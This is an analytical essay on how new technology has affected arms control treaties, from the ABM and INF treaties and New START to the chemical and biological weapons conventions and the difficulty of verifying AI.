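President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1983, a research program that included lasers and particle beams in space. In 1985 his administration proposed a broad reading of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty that would allow more testing. Its supporters pointed out that the treaty described a missile defence system as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars, which they read as limiting the main bans to the technology of 1972. They also argued that Agreed Statement D,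 which called for discussing limits on systems based on new physical principles, would have been unnecessary if those bans already covered lasers. On this reading, a state could develop and test a laser in space and would only have to discuss limits on it.

Supporters of the narrow reading thought the word "currently" introduced a list of examples. They held that the treaty covered anything built to stop a long-range missile, so the ban on space-based defences included lasers. On this reading, Statement D still had a purpose because the treaty permitted fixed defences on land. A state could develop and test a fixed land-based laser but could not deploy it unless both sides amended the treaty.

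The narrow reading fits the documents better. A State Department explanation of the treaty describes the ban on developing, testing and deploying space-based systems without any exception for new technology, and lists the ban on deploying new types of component separately. The broad reading would also have had the odd result of banning tests of ordinary interceptors in space while allowing tests of more advanced weapons there.

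The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence*, which defended the broad reading, argued that under the narrow one the United States could not realistically test space-based rockets or bring airborne optical sensors up to full missile-defence performance. The rockets are an awkward example, because a rocket that hits a warhead arguably uses no new physical principle. Under pressure from Congress, the Reagan administration kept its tests within the narrow reading. The treaty remained in force after the dispute ended, and nobody deployed a space laser.

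The clearest violation involved old technology. The treaty required early-warning radars to be on a country's borders and face outward, but the Soviet Union built one in the interior, near Krasnoyarsk. According to the U.S. Senate report, Moscow eventually admitted the violation and corrected it.

In the 1990s the parties tried to update the treaty for a more ordinary development, faster interceptors against shorter-range missiles. Under the compromise described in the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*, the treaty would not limit interceptors slower than 3 kilometres per second, provided nobody tested them against targets faster than 5 kilometres per second or with ranges above 3,500 kilometres. The same testing rule would apply to faster interceptors, but each country would decide for itself whether those complied with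 the treaty. A joint statement by the two presidents, printed in the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (1997), also ruled out space-based components "based on other physical principles" for these defences. The 1997 agreements never took effect.

President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on 13 December 2001, and the United States left six months later. The encyclopedia article *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* reports that the administration cited the risk of nuclear blackmail by a rogue state. Within days of the withdrawal, workers broke ground in Alaska on a missile defence site that the treaty had banned. The 1972 text fully covered the site's ground-launched interceptors, and the United States left because the treaty still applied and prohibited a defence it now wanted.

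The bargain behind the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty failed, but not because the parties were hostile to each other. The United States and Russia signed the Moscow Treaty on reducing warheads on 24 May 2002, less than three weeks before the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect. Better interceptors made a limited defence more practical, but the main change was in which enemy Washington worried about.

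### The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, nuclear and conventional, with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. A complete ban is easier to verify than a numerical limit because finding a single missile proves a violation. The U.S. Senate report calls the inspections under INF and START "an immense success". The INF inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, and each side then had to rely on its own intelligence.

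In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which it later identified as the 9M729. Russia replied that the missile's range was under 500 kilometres. According to US officials, Russia had tested it over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles intended for ships or aircraft, and over short distances from a mobile launcher. Neither kind of test would necessarily have looked like a violation on its own, but the officials said that the two together had allowed Russia to develop a mobile missile with a prohibited range.

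Russia also complained about the American missile defence site in Romania, which used launchers derived from naval ones that can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. Washington said the land version lacked the equipment to do so. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile from a launcher of the same family, which helped explain why Russia had been suspicious.

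Russia also objected to armed drones. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an uncrewed, self-propelled vehicle that relies on aerodynamic lift for most of its flight, and an armed drone fits that description. The United States answered that, unlike missiles, drones return to base. The drafters probably never intended to ban armed drones, but their wording covered them.

Nelson (2022), in *How Emerging Technology Is Breaking Arms Control*, attributes the treaty's end to disputes over newer technologies, including missiles and drones. This is fair for drones but much less so for Russia's 9M729 missile. The treaty was mainly meant to eliminate ground-launched missiles in this range, so its text already covered the 9M729. If the American account is right, Russia violated a rule that was not obsolete. American intelligence also detected the problem, though the United States did not publicly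 name the missile until 2017.

China had never joined the treaty and had built a large force of missiles in the banned range, which US officials gave as another reason to leave. The United States gave notice in February 2019, and the treaty ended that August.

### New START and Russia's new weapons

New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads and 800 launchers and bombers in total. Its text, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), allowed either side to raise the question in a joint body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, when it believed "a new kind of strategic offensive arm" was emerging. The other side did not have to agree to any limits or stop developing the weapon during the talks.

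President Putin unveiled several new weapons in March 2018. The following year, two senior American officials told the Senate that Russia was developing weapons that would not count under New START, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020). Vaddi (2019), in *Bringing Russia's New Nuclear Weapons Into New START*, found that the treaty's coverage differed from weapon to weapon. Vaddi, who had served on the American delegation to the treaty's commission, reported the test US officials gave the Senate in 2010 for deciding what qualified as a new kind of weapon. It had to be nuclear-armed, have strategic range and not already count under the treaty.

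| Weapon | What it is | Did New START cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Avangard | A glider that rides on a long-range missile, then manoeuvres towards its target | Yes. The missile counted as a missile and the glider as a warhead |
| Kinzhal on the MiG-31 | A ballistic missile carried by an interceptor aircraft | No. The aircraft's range is about 1,250 kilometres, and a heavy bomber needed more than 8,000 |
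| Kinzhal on the Tu-22M3 | The same missile on a bomber with a range of nearly 7,000 kilometres | Not automatically, but the United States could argue that the combination was a new kind |
| Poseidon | A nuclear-powered, uncrewed torpedo | Not automatically, though it would probably have passed the test for a new kind |
| Burevestnik | A nuclear-powered cruise missile | The same as Poseidon |

New START would not have covered most weapons like Russia's Avangard. Péczeli (2024) explains in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies* that the treaty did not cover weapons that follow a ballistic path for less than half of their flight, which excludes gliders in general. It covered Avangard because an intercontinental ballistic missile carries the glider. Russia showed the system to American inspectors in November 2019.

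Counting Avangard gliders towards the warhead limit prevented Russia from adding an unlimited number of them to its arsenal, though it did not address their ability to evade missile defences. Russia reportedly planned to build no more than 60. In July 2019 it had 1,461 deployed warheads, only 89 below the limit, so most further additions would have had to replace existing warheads.

The weapons that New START did not cover had little effect during its lifetime. Kinzhal, when carried by a MiG-31, is a regional weapon of a kind the treaty was never meant to limit. In 2019 Vaddi thought neither Poseidon nor Burevestnik was likely to enter service before the treaty ended, even if it was extended, and Russia was still testing both in October 2025. Including Kinzhal on the Tu-22M3 would have been harder than including Avangard, because Russia had never opened that bomber's airfields to inspectors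 and would probably have wanted concessions.

### How New START ended

Inspections under the treaty stopped for reasons unrelated to these weapons. Both sides paused visits in 2020 during the Covid-19 pandemic. In August 2022, six months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to resume them, saying that Western travel restrictions kept its inspectors from working in the United States. In February 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty. He linked the suspension to Western support for Ukraine, including alleged help with attacks on Russian bomber bases, and asked why Russia should let Americans inspect such sites.

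*Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026) also mentions dissatisfaction with how the parties had implemented parts of the treaty. The war was probably the main reason, since Russia had agreed to a five-year extension only two years earlier.

Russia promised to keep observing the numerical limits, but stopped sending data and notifications. The United States withheld its own in response. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expresses high confidence that Russia did not go far above the limits in 2024, but adds that Russia was probably close to 1,550 deployed warheads for much of the year and might at times have exceeded that number slightly. Satellites can count missiles but cannot see how many warheads each one carries, which inspectors had been able to check on up to ten missiles a year.

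Verification failed because Moscow kept inspectors out. No new technology had defeated the agreed methods, and inspectors could have resumed the same checks as soon as they were let in. The State Department judged that Russia's non-compliance did not threaten American national security. From 2022 Russia also refused to convene the commission, so the United States had nowhere to use the procedure for raising the issue of new weapons.

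New START's text limited it to ten years plus one extension of up to five, which the parties used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the treaty's limits for another year after it expired. BusinessDay reports that Moscow complained Washington never formally replied. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. President Trump called the same day for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty", according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026). The two governments were not negotiating one at the time.

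China was central to the American explanation. The day before New START expired, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that true arms control had to include China because of its rapidly growing arsenal (Kimball, *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*, 2026). Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary for arms control, told diplomats in Geneva that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026" (RFE/RL, 2026).

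The Pentagon estimated in 2024 that China had more than 600 nuclear warheads and would have over 1,000 by 2030. If the United States and Russia each had 1,550 warheads and China had 1,000, the United States would face 2,550 with 1,550 of its own. Some American planners find this unacceptable because they want to be able to target both rivals' forces at once. The numbers matter less to someone who thinks deterrence requires only a second-strike force, which a larger Chinese arsenal does not necessarily endanger. Whether the build-up makes the bargain unacceptable to an American government could therefore depend on which view that government holds.

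Washington's complaints did include new weapons. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, in Arms Control Today, reports that DiNanno's two priorities are to include all Russian nuclear weapons, "both novel and existing strategic systems", and to address China's nuclear growth. DiNanno also called Russia's advantage in tactical nuclear weapons, which are designed for battlefield use, an "intolerable disadvantage" to the United States. Tactical weapons were already decades old when the two sides signed New START, which did not cover them. Russia's novel systems may have strengthened the case against another extension, but a treaty covering all of them would still not have limited China or restored the inspections.

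### Which kind of failure, and how quickly?

| Treaty | Development | Time it took to matter | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | MIRVs | The Soviet Union began deploying them 2 years after signature, and 6 years after the first American test | Scope, by choice, which then upset the bargain |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Lasers and other new kinds of defence | 13 years until the dispute over Statement D; nobody deployed them | None, because the treaty survived the dispute |
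| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Defence against small arsenals | 29 years until the United States gave notice | Bargain |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | The 9M729 missile | Nearly 27 years until the public accusation | Alleged violation, with a bargain that China's missiles had weakened |
| New START, 2010 | Avangard | 8 years until Putin unveiled it | None, because the treaty covered it |
| New START, 2010 | War in Ukraine and China's build-up | Nearly 13 years until the suspension and 16 until expiry | Verification, because Russia refused inspections, then bargain |

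Only SALT I had a gap in its text that quickly changed the balance of power, and its negotiators left that gap deliberately. No new technology made the agreed monitoring useless, though MIRVs would have done so if the parties had agreed to limit warheads and relied on satellites to count them. Bargain failures did the most damage, and they mainly reflected a change in what a government wanted or the growth of a country outside the treaty.

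These long intervals gave governments time, and faster science might shorten them. If everything had happened ten times faster, the two years in which the parties could have verified a MIRV ban by watching tests would have shrunk to about ten weeks. A tenfold acceleration is unlikely for MIRVs, because flight tests need missiles and test ranges. But even a twofold acceleration would have ended that period before the SALT talks began. Of the four cases, this one best supports the surprise argument, because technical progress set a deadline that slow diplomacy could miss.

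Four famous cases cannot show how often surprise breaks treaties. Canfil's *System Shocks* finds that only some technologies that disrupt military affairs also disrupt treaties. Histories of well-known disputes tend to miss inventions that treaties survived without a dispute, which makes technology look more harmful to treaties than it is. They also miss treaties that governments never signed because a weapon was developing too quickly, which makes technology look less harmful. All four cases involve the same two rivals, so they are weak evidence about treaties with many members or states with less experience of inspections.

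The cases are also related. The missile defences the Soviet Union built around Moscow in the 1960s were a major justification for American MIRVs, and Vaddi sees Avangard as a response to the defences the United States pursued after leaving the ABM Treaty. In both cases, one government decided to build defences, and its rival then developed the new weapon to get past them.

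## Chemical and biological treaties under scientific change

Nearly every state belongs to the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, but science has kept advancing since they were signed. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of both kinds of weapon in war. Later treaties also ban making and keeping biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993). *Convergent Flexibility* (Canfil, 2026) argues that general wording survives new technology better than detailed wording. Its main evidence is an experiment with lawyers, but it also compares how the short Protocol applied to new tear gases in the 1960s with how the long Chemical Weapons Convention applied to novichok, a family of nerve agents, in 2018. The comparison is useful, although Canfil misdescribes what the Convention bans.

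### Tear gas and the Geneva Protocol

The Protocol has fewer than 350 words and no verification provisions. It condemns the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases, and of all analogous liquids, materials or devices". In March 1965 news broke that American and South Vietnamese forces had used tear gas in combat, including types much stronger than the older ones. Police forces commonly used tear gas, so American officials expected the world to dismiss the criticism as communist propaganda. But close allies also complained, and the Protocol makes no exception for gases that seldom kill.

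The United States had helped write the Protocol but had never ratified it. President Nixon wanted to join to gain influence over talks on a new chemical weapons treaty, and asked officials whether the country could do so and keep its tear gas. In August 1969 they concluded that "probably the balance of opinion" was against this, as Canfil reports, and that only Australia and Portugal would openly support the American reading. That December the UN General Assembly voted by 80 to 3, with 36 abstentions, that the law embodied in the Protocol prohibited all chemical agents in international wars. In April 1975 President Ford renounced the first use of tear gas in war, except for a few defensive uses such as controlling rioting prisoners, and the United States joined the Protocol.

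Canfil considers this a success for general wording, because the Protocol restrained a new weapon without an amendment. But the restraint was slow and incomplete. American forces used thousands of tonnes of tear gas in Vietnam after the first complaints, and Ford's order came two years after the last American combat troops had left. Ford also maintained that the Protocol did not cover tear gas, and presented the order as national policy rather than a legal duty. The broad wording therefore made using tear gas politically damaging but did not settle whether it was legal. The Chemical Weapons Convention settled this for its members by explicitly forbidding the use of riot control agents "as a method of warfare".

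### What the Chemical Weapons Convention bans

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon as any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for making one, unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose such as medicine, industry or protection against chemical weapons. The type and quantity must also fit that purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general-purpose criterion. Canfil makes the common mistake of writing that the Convention "exhaustively enumerates all banned substances", and that Russia could use novichok without breaching it because novichok was not on the list.

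Cities use chlorine to purify water, and it is not on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists, but it becomes a chemical weapon under the Convention when someone drops it on people. In 2023, investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Convention's inspections, found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped chlorine on Douma in 2018.

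The lists, called schedules, are instead used for declarations and inspections. Governments must declare facilities that handle listed chemicals above set amounts, and the OPCW inspects many of them. A list is necessary because factory managers need to know what to report, and because instruments can identify a molecule but not its owner's intentions. The Convention also requires declarations for large plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, but a laboratory making a few grams would fall far below the threshold.

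Any member of the Convention can demand a challenge inspection of a suspected site, even if the chemical is unlisted. No member did so in the Convention's first 25 years.

### Novichok and the schedules

Soviet chemists developed novichok in secret during the Cold War. According to Canfil, one stated goal of their program was to find a legal way round the treaty that diplomats were then negotiating.

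| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1992 | Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the program, helps to reveal it in the press |
| January 1993 | Governments begin signing the Convention |
| September 2017 | The OPCW confirms that Russia has destroyed all the chemical weapons it declared, nearly 40,000 tonnes |
| March 2018 | Attackers poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England |
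| November 2019 | The Convention's members agree to add four entries to the strictest schedule |
| June 2020 | The new entries take effect |
| August 2020 | Alexei Navalny, a Russian opposition leader, falls ill in Siberia from a nerve agent that resembles the new entries but is not on the list |

The Skripals survived, although Canfil writes that they died. Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died that July after handling a discarded perfume bottle that contained the poison.

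Other governments called the attack illegal without waiting for a new list. Eleven days after the attack, the leaders of Britain, France, Germany and the United States declared that any such use by a member state was "a clear violation" of the Convention. Russia denied involvement and did not argue that the attack was lawful because the chemical was unlisted. After Navalny's poisoning, the OPCW said that poisoning anyone with a nerve agent counts as using a chemical weapon.

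Novichok exposed a gap in verification much more than in the prohibition. Before June 2020, the schedules did not require anyone to report making it. If Russia held it as a weapon, Russia should still have declared it, because the duty to declare chemical weapons rests on the treaty's broad definition, not on the schedules. The OPCW could confirm that Russia had destroyed what it declared, but not that it had declared everything. Listing Novichok earlier would probably have made little difference, because an assassination requires very little of it and a government that hides a weapon will not report it merely because it is listed.

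The attempt to close the gap shows how hard it is to write a list that prevents evasion without covering a vast number of substances that nobody would use as a weapon. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two broad families of chemicals. By one estimate that Canfil cites, these would have covered at least 300 billion possible molecules, many of them barely toxic. Russia's narrower version of the same families would have covered seven. The members eventually adopted broad families, but the agent used against Navalny was still outside them.

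This weakens Canfil's reading considerably, but not completely. Canfil suggests that a general ban on nerve agents would have prevented Russia from plausibly claiming to comply, but the Convention already contained an even broader ban, so the case does not show a government escaping a treaty through a loophole. But novichok did test a general rule and a specific list within the same treaty. The rule covered the new agent immediately, while the list took 27 months to include it and then omitted the next one. Because the weapon and the governments were the same, this tests Canfil's theory more fairly than comparing treaties signed 68 years apart, and it supports the claim that specific wording becomes outdated.

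Novichok is also a poor example of scientific surprise. Mirzayanov revealed its existence more than 25 years before the Salisbury attack. The OPCW's scientific advisers mentioned novichok before the Convention's 2013 review, but wrote that they had too little information to comment on whether it existed. Secrecy and a lack of official curiosity seem to explain the delay better than the pace of advances in chemistry does.

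### AI and the limits of lists

In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported using drug-discovery software to search for poisons instead of medicines. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons and many new substances. The researchers made none of them. Predicting toxicity is far from producing a usable weapon, and nobody knows how many of the predictions were right.

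Even if most of the predictions were wrong, the demonstration exposed a weakness in controlling chemicals by list. Software could suggest candidates in an afternoon, while diplomats had needed more than two years to add four entries. The general-purpose criterion still covers every one of those molecules if someone makes it as a weapon, so the demonstration did not create a gap in the ban.

The OPCW's scientific advisers gave AI a section in their 2018 report on new science and held a two-day workshop on it in June 2022. In October 2024, Morocco and the OPCW hosted a conference on AI and the Convention, with 190 participants from 46 member states. According to the OPCW (2025), the conference stressed that all regions should have access to the benefits of AI, and that AI could help developing countries carry out the Convention.

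A temporary group of 15 experts spent 2025 studying AI for the OPCW. The European Union and the United States contributed money, and China hosted a meeting. The group's report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warns that AI could reduce the time and expertise needed to design toxic chemicals. It also considers largely automated laboratories that take instructions remotely, which the experts found mostly in advanced research but expected to spread. If chemical work depends less on experienced people, the traditional signs of a weapons program may change.

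None of the group's 16 recommendations is to change the schedules. The experts want the OPCW to keep monitoring AI, contact companies that offer chemical design tools to the public without checking users, and list signs of misuse that national authorities could recognise. They also suggest that the OPCW use AI to map chemicals closely related to known agents, including how instruments would detect them. This might help inspectors recognise an unlisted substance, and it suits the problem better than a longer schedule. But the map could also be useful to a poisoner, so the OPCW would have to guard it carefully.

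Some of the recommendations show how much basic work remains. The group wants the OPCW to make all past and present declarations machine-readable, and to hire data scientists and software engineers. It also concluded that change is too fast for any single study to remain sufficient. The OPCW already has inspectors, laboratories and a scientific advisory board, whereas the biological treaty has no equivalent organisation.

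### A biological ban that nobody can check

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, has 189 members. Its ban is as general as the chemical one, covering germs and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production" if their type and quantity have no peaceful justification. It has no list that could go out of date, and its review conferences have repeatedly confirmed that it applies to new science. In August 2026 Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who chairs talks on strengthening the treaty, drew attention to reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. The Convention already bans making such a virus as a weapon, so it doesn't need to be amended to cover one.

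The weakness of the Biological Weapons Convention is that no organisation checks whether states comply. The Soviet Union helped to write the treaty and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. When anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979, killing at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed infected meat. Other governments were suspicious but could not demand an inspection, and Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992. The treaty already clearly banned the programme, so better wording would not have stopped it.

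*The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026), a series of reports by Richard Guthrie, who observed the talks, gives a more favorable view of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). Biological weapons did not become widespread, though many commentators had feared they would, and Guthrie gives the Convention much of the credit. This is plausible, but many states might have avoided such weapons anyway, because germs act slowly and are hard to control in battle.

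In the 1990s, members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol that would have required states to declare certain facilities and accept visits to them. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its officials argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk.

Their objection clearly illustrates the transparency-security trade-off, which is especially hard in biology. Vaccine and weapons makers can use much of the same equipment, so an inspector may have to learn a good deal about a company's work to tell them apart. Counting stocks is also less useful than for missiles, because germs multiply. Politics mattered too. Other governments had been willing to continue, and less than five months later the same American administration gave notice that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, with AI playing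 no part in either decision.

### The talks in late 2026

Verification returned to the formal agenda only in 2022, when a review conference created a working group with a mandate to improve the treaty "in all its aspects" (BWC Working Group, *Draft final report of the Working Group*, 2025). The group failed to adopt its draft final report in December 2025 (CBW Events, *Closure of WG7, some reflections*, 2025). It met again in February 2026 and made what CBW Events calls "modest progress" (*The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections*, 2026).

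By the end of the next session, in August, delegates had agreed on 93.5 percent of the text, formally or informally. A deal was less close than that figure suggests. Agreement on each paragraph is provisional and lapses if the whole report fails. On the first day of the session, some delegations objected to paragraphs they had already accepted in informal talks. The chair set aside the disputes over economic sanctions, the role of the annual meeting of members, and whether the new bodies would have to decide by consensus.

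Delegates had agreed much of the text for a new body to review scientific developments and report to members every year. They found it harder to agree on who could pay into a fund for international cooperation and whether importing countries could challenge a refusal to sell them equipment or materials. These disputes have little to do with the speed of science. CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions. In August the United States was also alone on some points, including its opposition to money from donors that are not member states, such as the European Union.

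The biological weapons talks work by consensus, so any participating government can block the result. Members of the chemical treaty can decide by vote. In June 2018, three months after the Salisbury attack, they voted 82 to 24, over Russian opposition, to let the OPCW identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria.

UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, scheduled the group's tenth session for 7 to 11 December 2026, the last before its mandate expires. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates on the opening day that AI and biotechnology were making it easier to obtain the means to develop biological weapons. *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that he also pointed out that the treaty has no permanent body to assess new science and no way to verify compliance.

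The next review conference is due in 2027 and the following one in 2032, so a missed decision could mean a five-year delay. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates have already wondered privately whether a different forum would do more to control biological weapons. Guthrie, writing for CBW Events, considers the Geneva Protocol an obvious choice. It bans the use of biological weapons, so it could provide a basis for investigating alleged attacks, but it does not ban making or keeping the weapons.

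Even if the talks succeed completely in December, the draft would set up another working group to discuss verification, not an inspectorate. In August, members still disagreed about whether any arrangements the group produced could be legally binding.

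## What collections of treaties show

Well-known disputes are a biased sample of arms control, so some researchers study large collections of treaties instead. In June 2024, a team at Uppsala University in Sweden released a large database of agreements made since 1817, which it extended a year later, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*. The team has not yet published its main papers on the data, but in April 2026 the centre gave about 60 practitioners, researchers and students two days to work with the database. Several groups published their results, which are preliminary.

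### Why verified treaties became rare

Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how much oversight they provide. Under those with the most oversight, an independent body can check what states report. Others rely on states to report on themselves, or only let them raise concerns with each other. About 50 agreements, nearly 40 percent, have no oversight. Seventeen agreements with independent verification date from the 1990s, none from the 2000s and two from the 2010s.

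These counts depend on definitions. Tefera and colleagues include New START among the verified agreements, although its inspectors were American and Russian officials rather than an independent body. The count of zero is also doubtful, because a 2006 treaty that made Central Asia a nuclear-weapon-free zone requires its members to accept international nuclear inspections. Even after a few such corrections, the count would still fall steeply from 17.

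The fall also looks too large to be chance, though the strength of this evidence depends on how many of the 17 agreements were independent. If all were, and each was equally likely to come in either decade, the probability that all came in the 1990s would be about 1 in 131,000. But many of them probably grew out of the same events, above all the end of the Cold War. If they came from only four independent political events, the probability would be 1 in 16.

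Tefera and colleagues attribute the fall to politics. They think verification requires mutual trust at a time when both sides are very vulnerable, and that this combination disappeared with the optimism that followed the Soviet collapse. But they also write that the most durable inspection systems appeared when adversaries had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to discover it, which sounds more like fear than trust.

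*Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* (Rakotoarimanga, 2026) offers a technological explanation. The United States, Russia and China are deploying hypersonic weapons and adding AI to their command systems, and older methods of inspection and monitoring work less well on both. Nelson made the related argument in 2022 that lists of controlled technologies were falling behind innovation.

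This may make the next treaty harder to write, but it cannot explain why the Moscow Treaty of 2002, which limited warheads on American and Russian missiles, had no verification. The two governments had a working method and chose not to include it. Inspectors went on checking those missiles under START until it expired in December 2009, and New START later revived inspections of the same kinds of missile.

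A better technological explanation is that negotiators first dealt with the weapons that were easier to inspect. By 2000, inspection systems covered long-range missiles and chemical weapons, and much of what remained, such as cyber weapons, was harder to inspect. This could explain why so few verified treaties appeared on new subjects, but not why governments let existing inspections end.

The other Uppsala studies also favour the political explanation, but none of them compares treaties with a measure of technical change, so they cannot properly test the two explanations against each other. *Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026) scored the verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100. The score combines six features, including the number of verification methods, how much inspectors can see, and whether inspections happen automatically. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored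 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk weapons.

| Agreement | Verification score |
|---|---|
| START | 58.7 |
| New START | 56.8 |
| INF Treaty | 53.7 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 48.8 |
| Open Skies Treaty, which allows observation flights | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 |
| Antarctic Treaty, which bans military activity there | 17.4 |
| Seabed Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons on the ocean floor | 13.8 |

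Miars and colleagues attribute the exceptions, such as the low score for biological weapons, to the politics of the negotiations. But they measured danger, not politics, and attributed to politics whatever danger did not explain. Biological weapons are also hard to inspect for, which would explain the same low score.

They also chose the weights themselves, giving the most influence to the number of methods and the depth of access, though users can change the weights in the online tool. The Antarctic Treaty shows how much such choices matter. It lets the states that run it send observers to any station at any time, which is deeper access than almost any other agreement allows, and it still scores 17.

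In *Signed but Not Sealed*, Sánchez García, Silva and colleagues (2026) asked whether a treaty's design predicts how many of its signatories fail to ratify it. They found no statistically significant link between the number that fail to ratify and the number of verification methods, the presence of dispute procedures, or whether the treaty had two parties or many. They suspect domestic politics matters more, but concede that a null result cannot show this. Negotiators may also leave out provisions they think a legislature would reject, which would hide the effect of design.

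Some of the underlying data are out of date or hard to interpret. The database lists 33 states that have signed but not ratified the Arms Trade Treaty, while Sánchez García and colleagues report 25 in current UN records. The database also correctly shows that nobody ratified the Iran deal, but the negotiators had designed the deal to avoid ratification.

### Telling weapons from civilian technology

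In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) start from the technology instead of the treaty. Almost every weapon has a civilian counterpart, so they ask how two features of a technology affect the chance of controlling it.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how people develop it, where they deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it from one use to the other. Heavy guns and armour distinguish a battleship from a cargo ship, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Inspectors need to see more when the two uses look alike.

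Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It tends to rise as the technology becomes cheaper and more versatile. Inspecting a drone factory could reveal a lot about many military and commercial drones, whereas inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about a country's tanks. High integration therefore worsens the trade-off between transparency and security.

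Vaynman and Volpe applied this scheme to 24 weapon technologies. Some changed over time, which gave 29 episodes.

| Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | How widely is it used? | Episodes | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Narrowly | 2 | Long-range rockets after 1970, early satellites | Agreements on both |
| Yes | Widely | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Many agreements, with limited inspections or none |
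| No | Narrowly | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology | Some agreements, with intrusive inspections or narrow bans |
| No | Widely | 5 | Cyber weapons, recent drones, modern biotechnology | Only the Biological Weapons Convention |

In the last group, called the "dead zone", inspectors would need to see a great deal that states could not safely show them.

Rockets became easier to control by treaty over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a missile freeze. American intelligence had found that Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the United States wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s missiles were kept in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and were still launched from well-known sites above ground. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the SALT agreements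 followed.

Military and civilian satellites became harder to tell apart during the 1970s. In the 1960s American intelligence could usually tell what a Soviet satellite was for. Civilian missions then turned to space stations, which required spacecraft to manoeuvre close to each other and dock. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. Moscow wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and Washington could not find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify, and that inspections could reveal too much.

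These talks are the best evidence that technology matters separately from politics. The same two governments signed SALT II in June 1979 while the satellite talks were stalling, and signed the INF Treaty in 1987, the year another round of satellite talks began. The technology differed between the two sets of talks while relations between the governments were the same. The comparison is imperfect because the Reagan administration also wanted to develop missile defences in space, so it had little reason to welcome a ban that might restrict them. Governments sometimes demand inspections that they expect the other side to refuse, as Kissinger apparently did over MIRVs, so an official complaint about verification may be an excuse.

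The counts are weaker evidence than the case histories. The first and last groups in the table together contain seven episodes, three of which have agreements. If technology made no difference, both episodes in the first group would still have agreements by chance about one time in seven.

The result also depends on how cases are coded. Vaynman and Volpe note that chemical and biological weapons are both specialised, and that both have civilian counterparts used throughout the economy. Yet they class chemical technology as narrow and modern biotechnology as widely integrated. If they had put chemistry in the dead zone too, that group would contain two agreements out of six, one of them with a large inspectorate. There may be good reasons for the difference, but it coincides with the divide between the chemical treaty, which has inspectors, and the biological treaty, which does not.

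### Is AI in the dead zone?

Vaynman and Volpe wrote in 2023 that technology does not determine whether states cooperate, and that they were isolating its effect with all else equal. They go further in the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, arguing that AI creates insurmountable barriers "regardless of political conditions". Checking an AI model would probably mean disclosing its algorithms, its training data and how its owner uses it. Military and civilian models look alike, and both are spreading through the rest of a state's activities.

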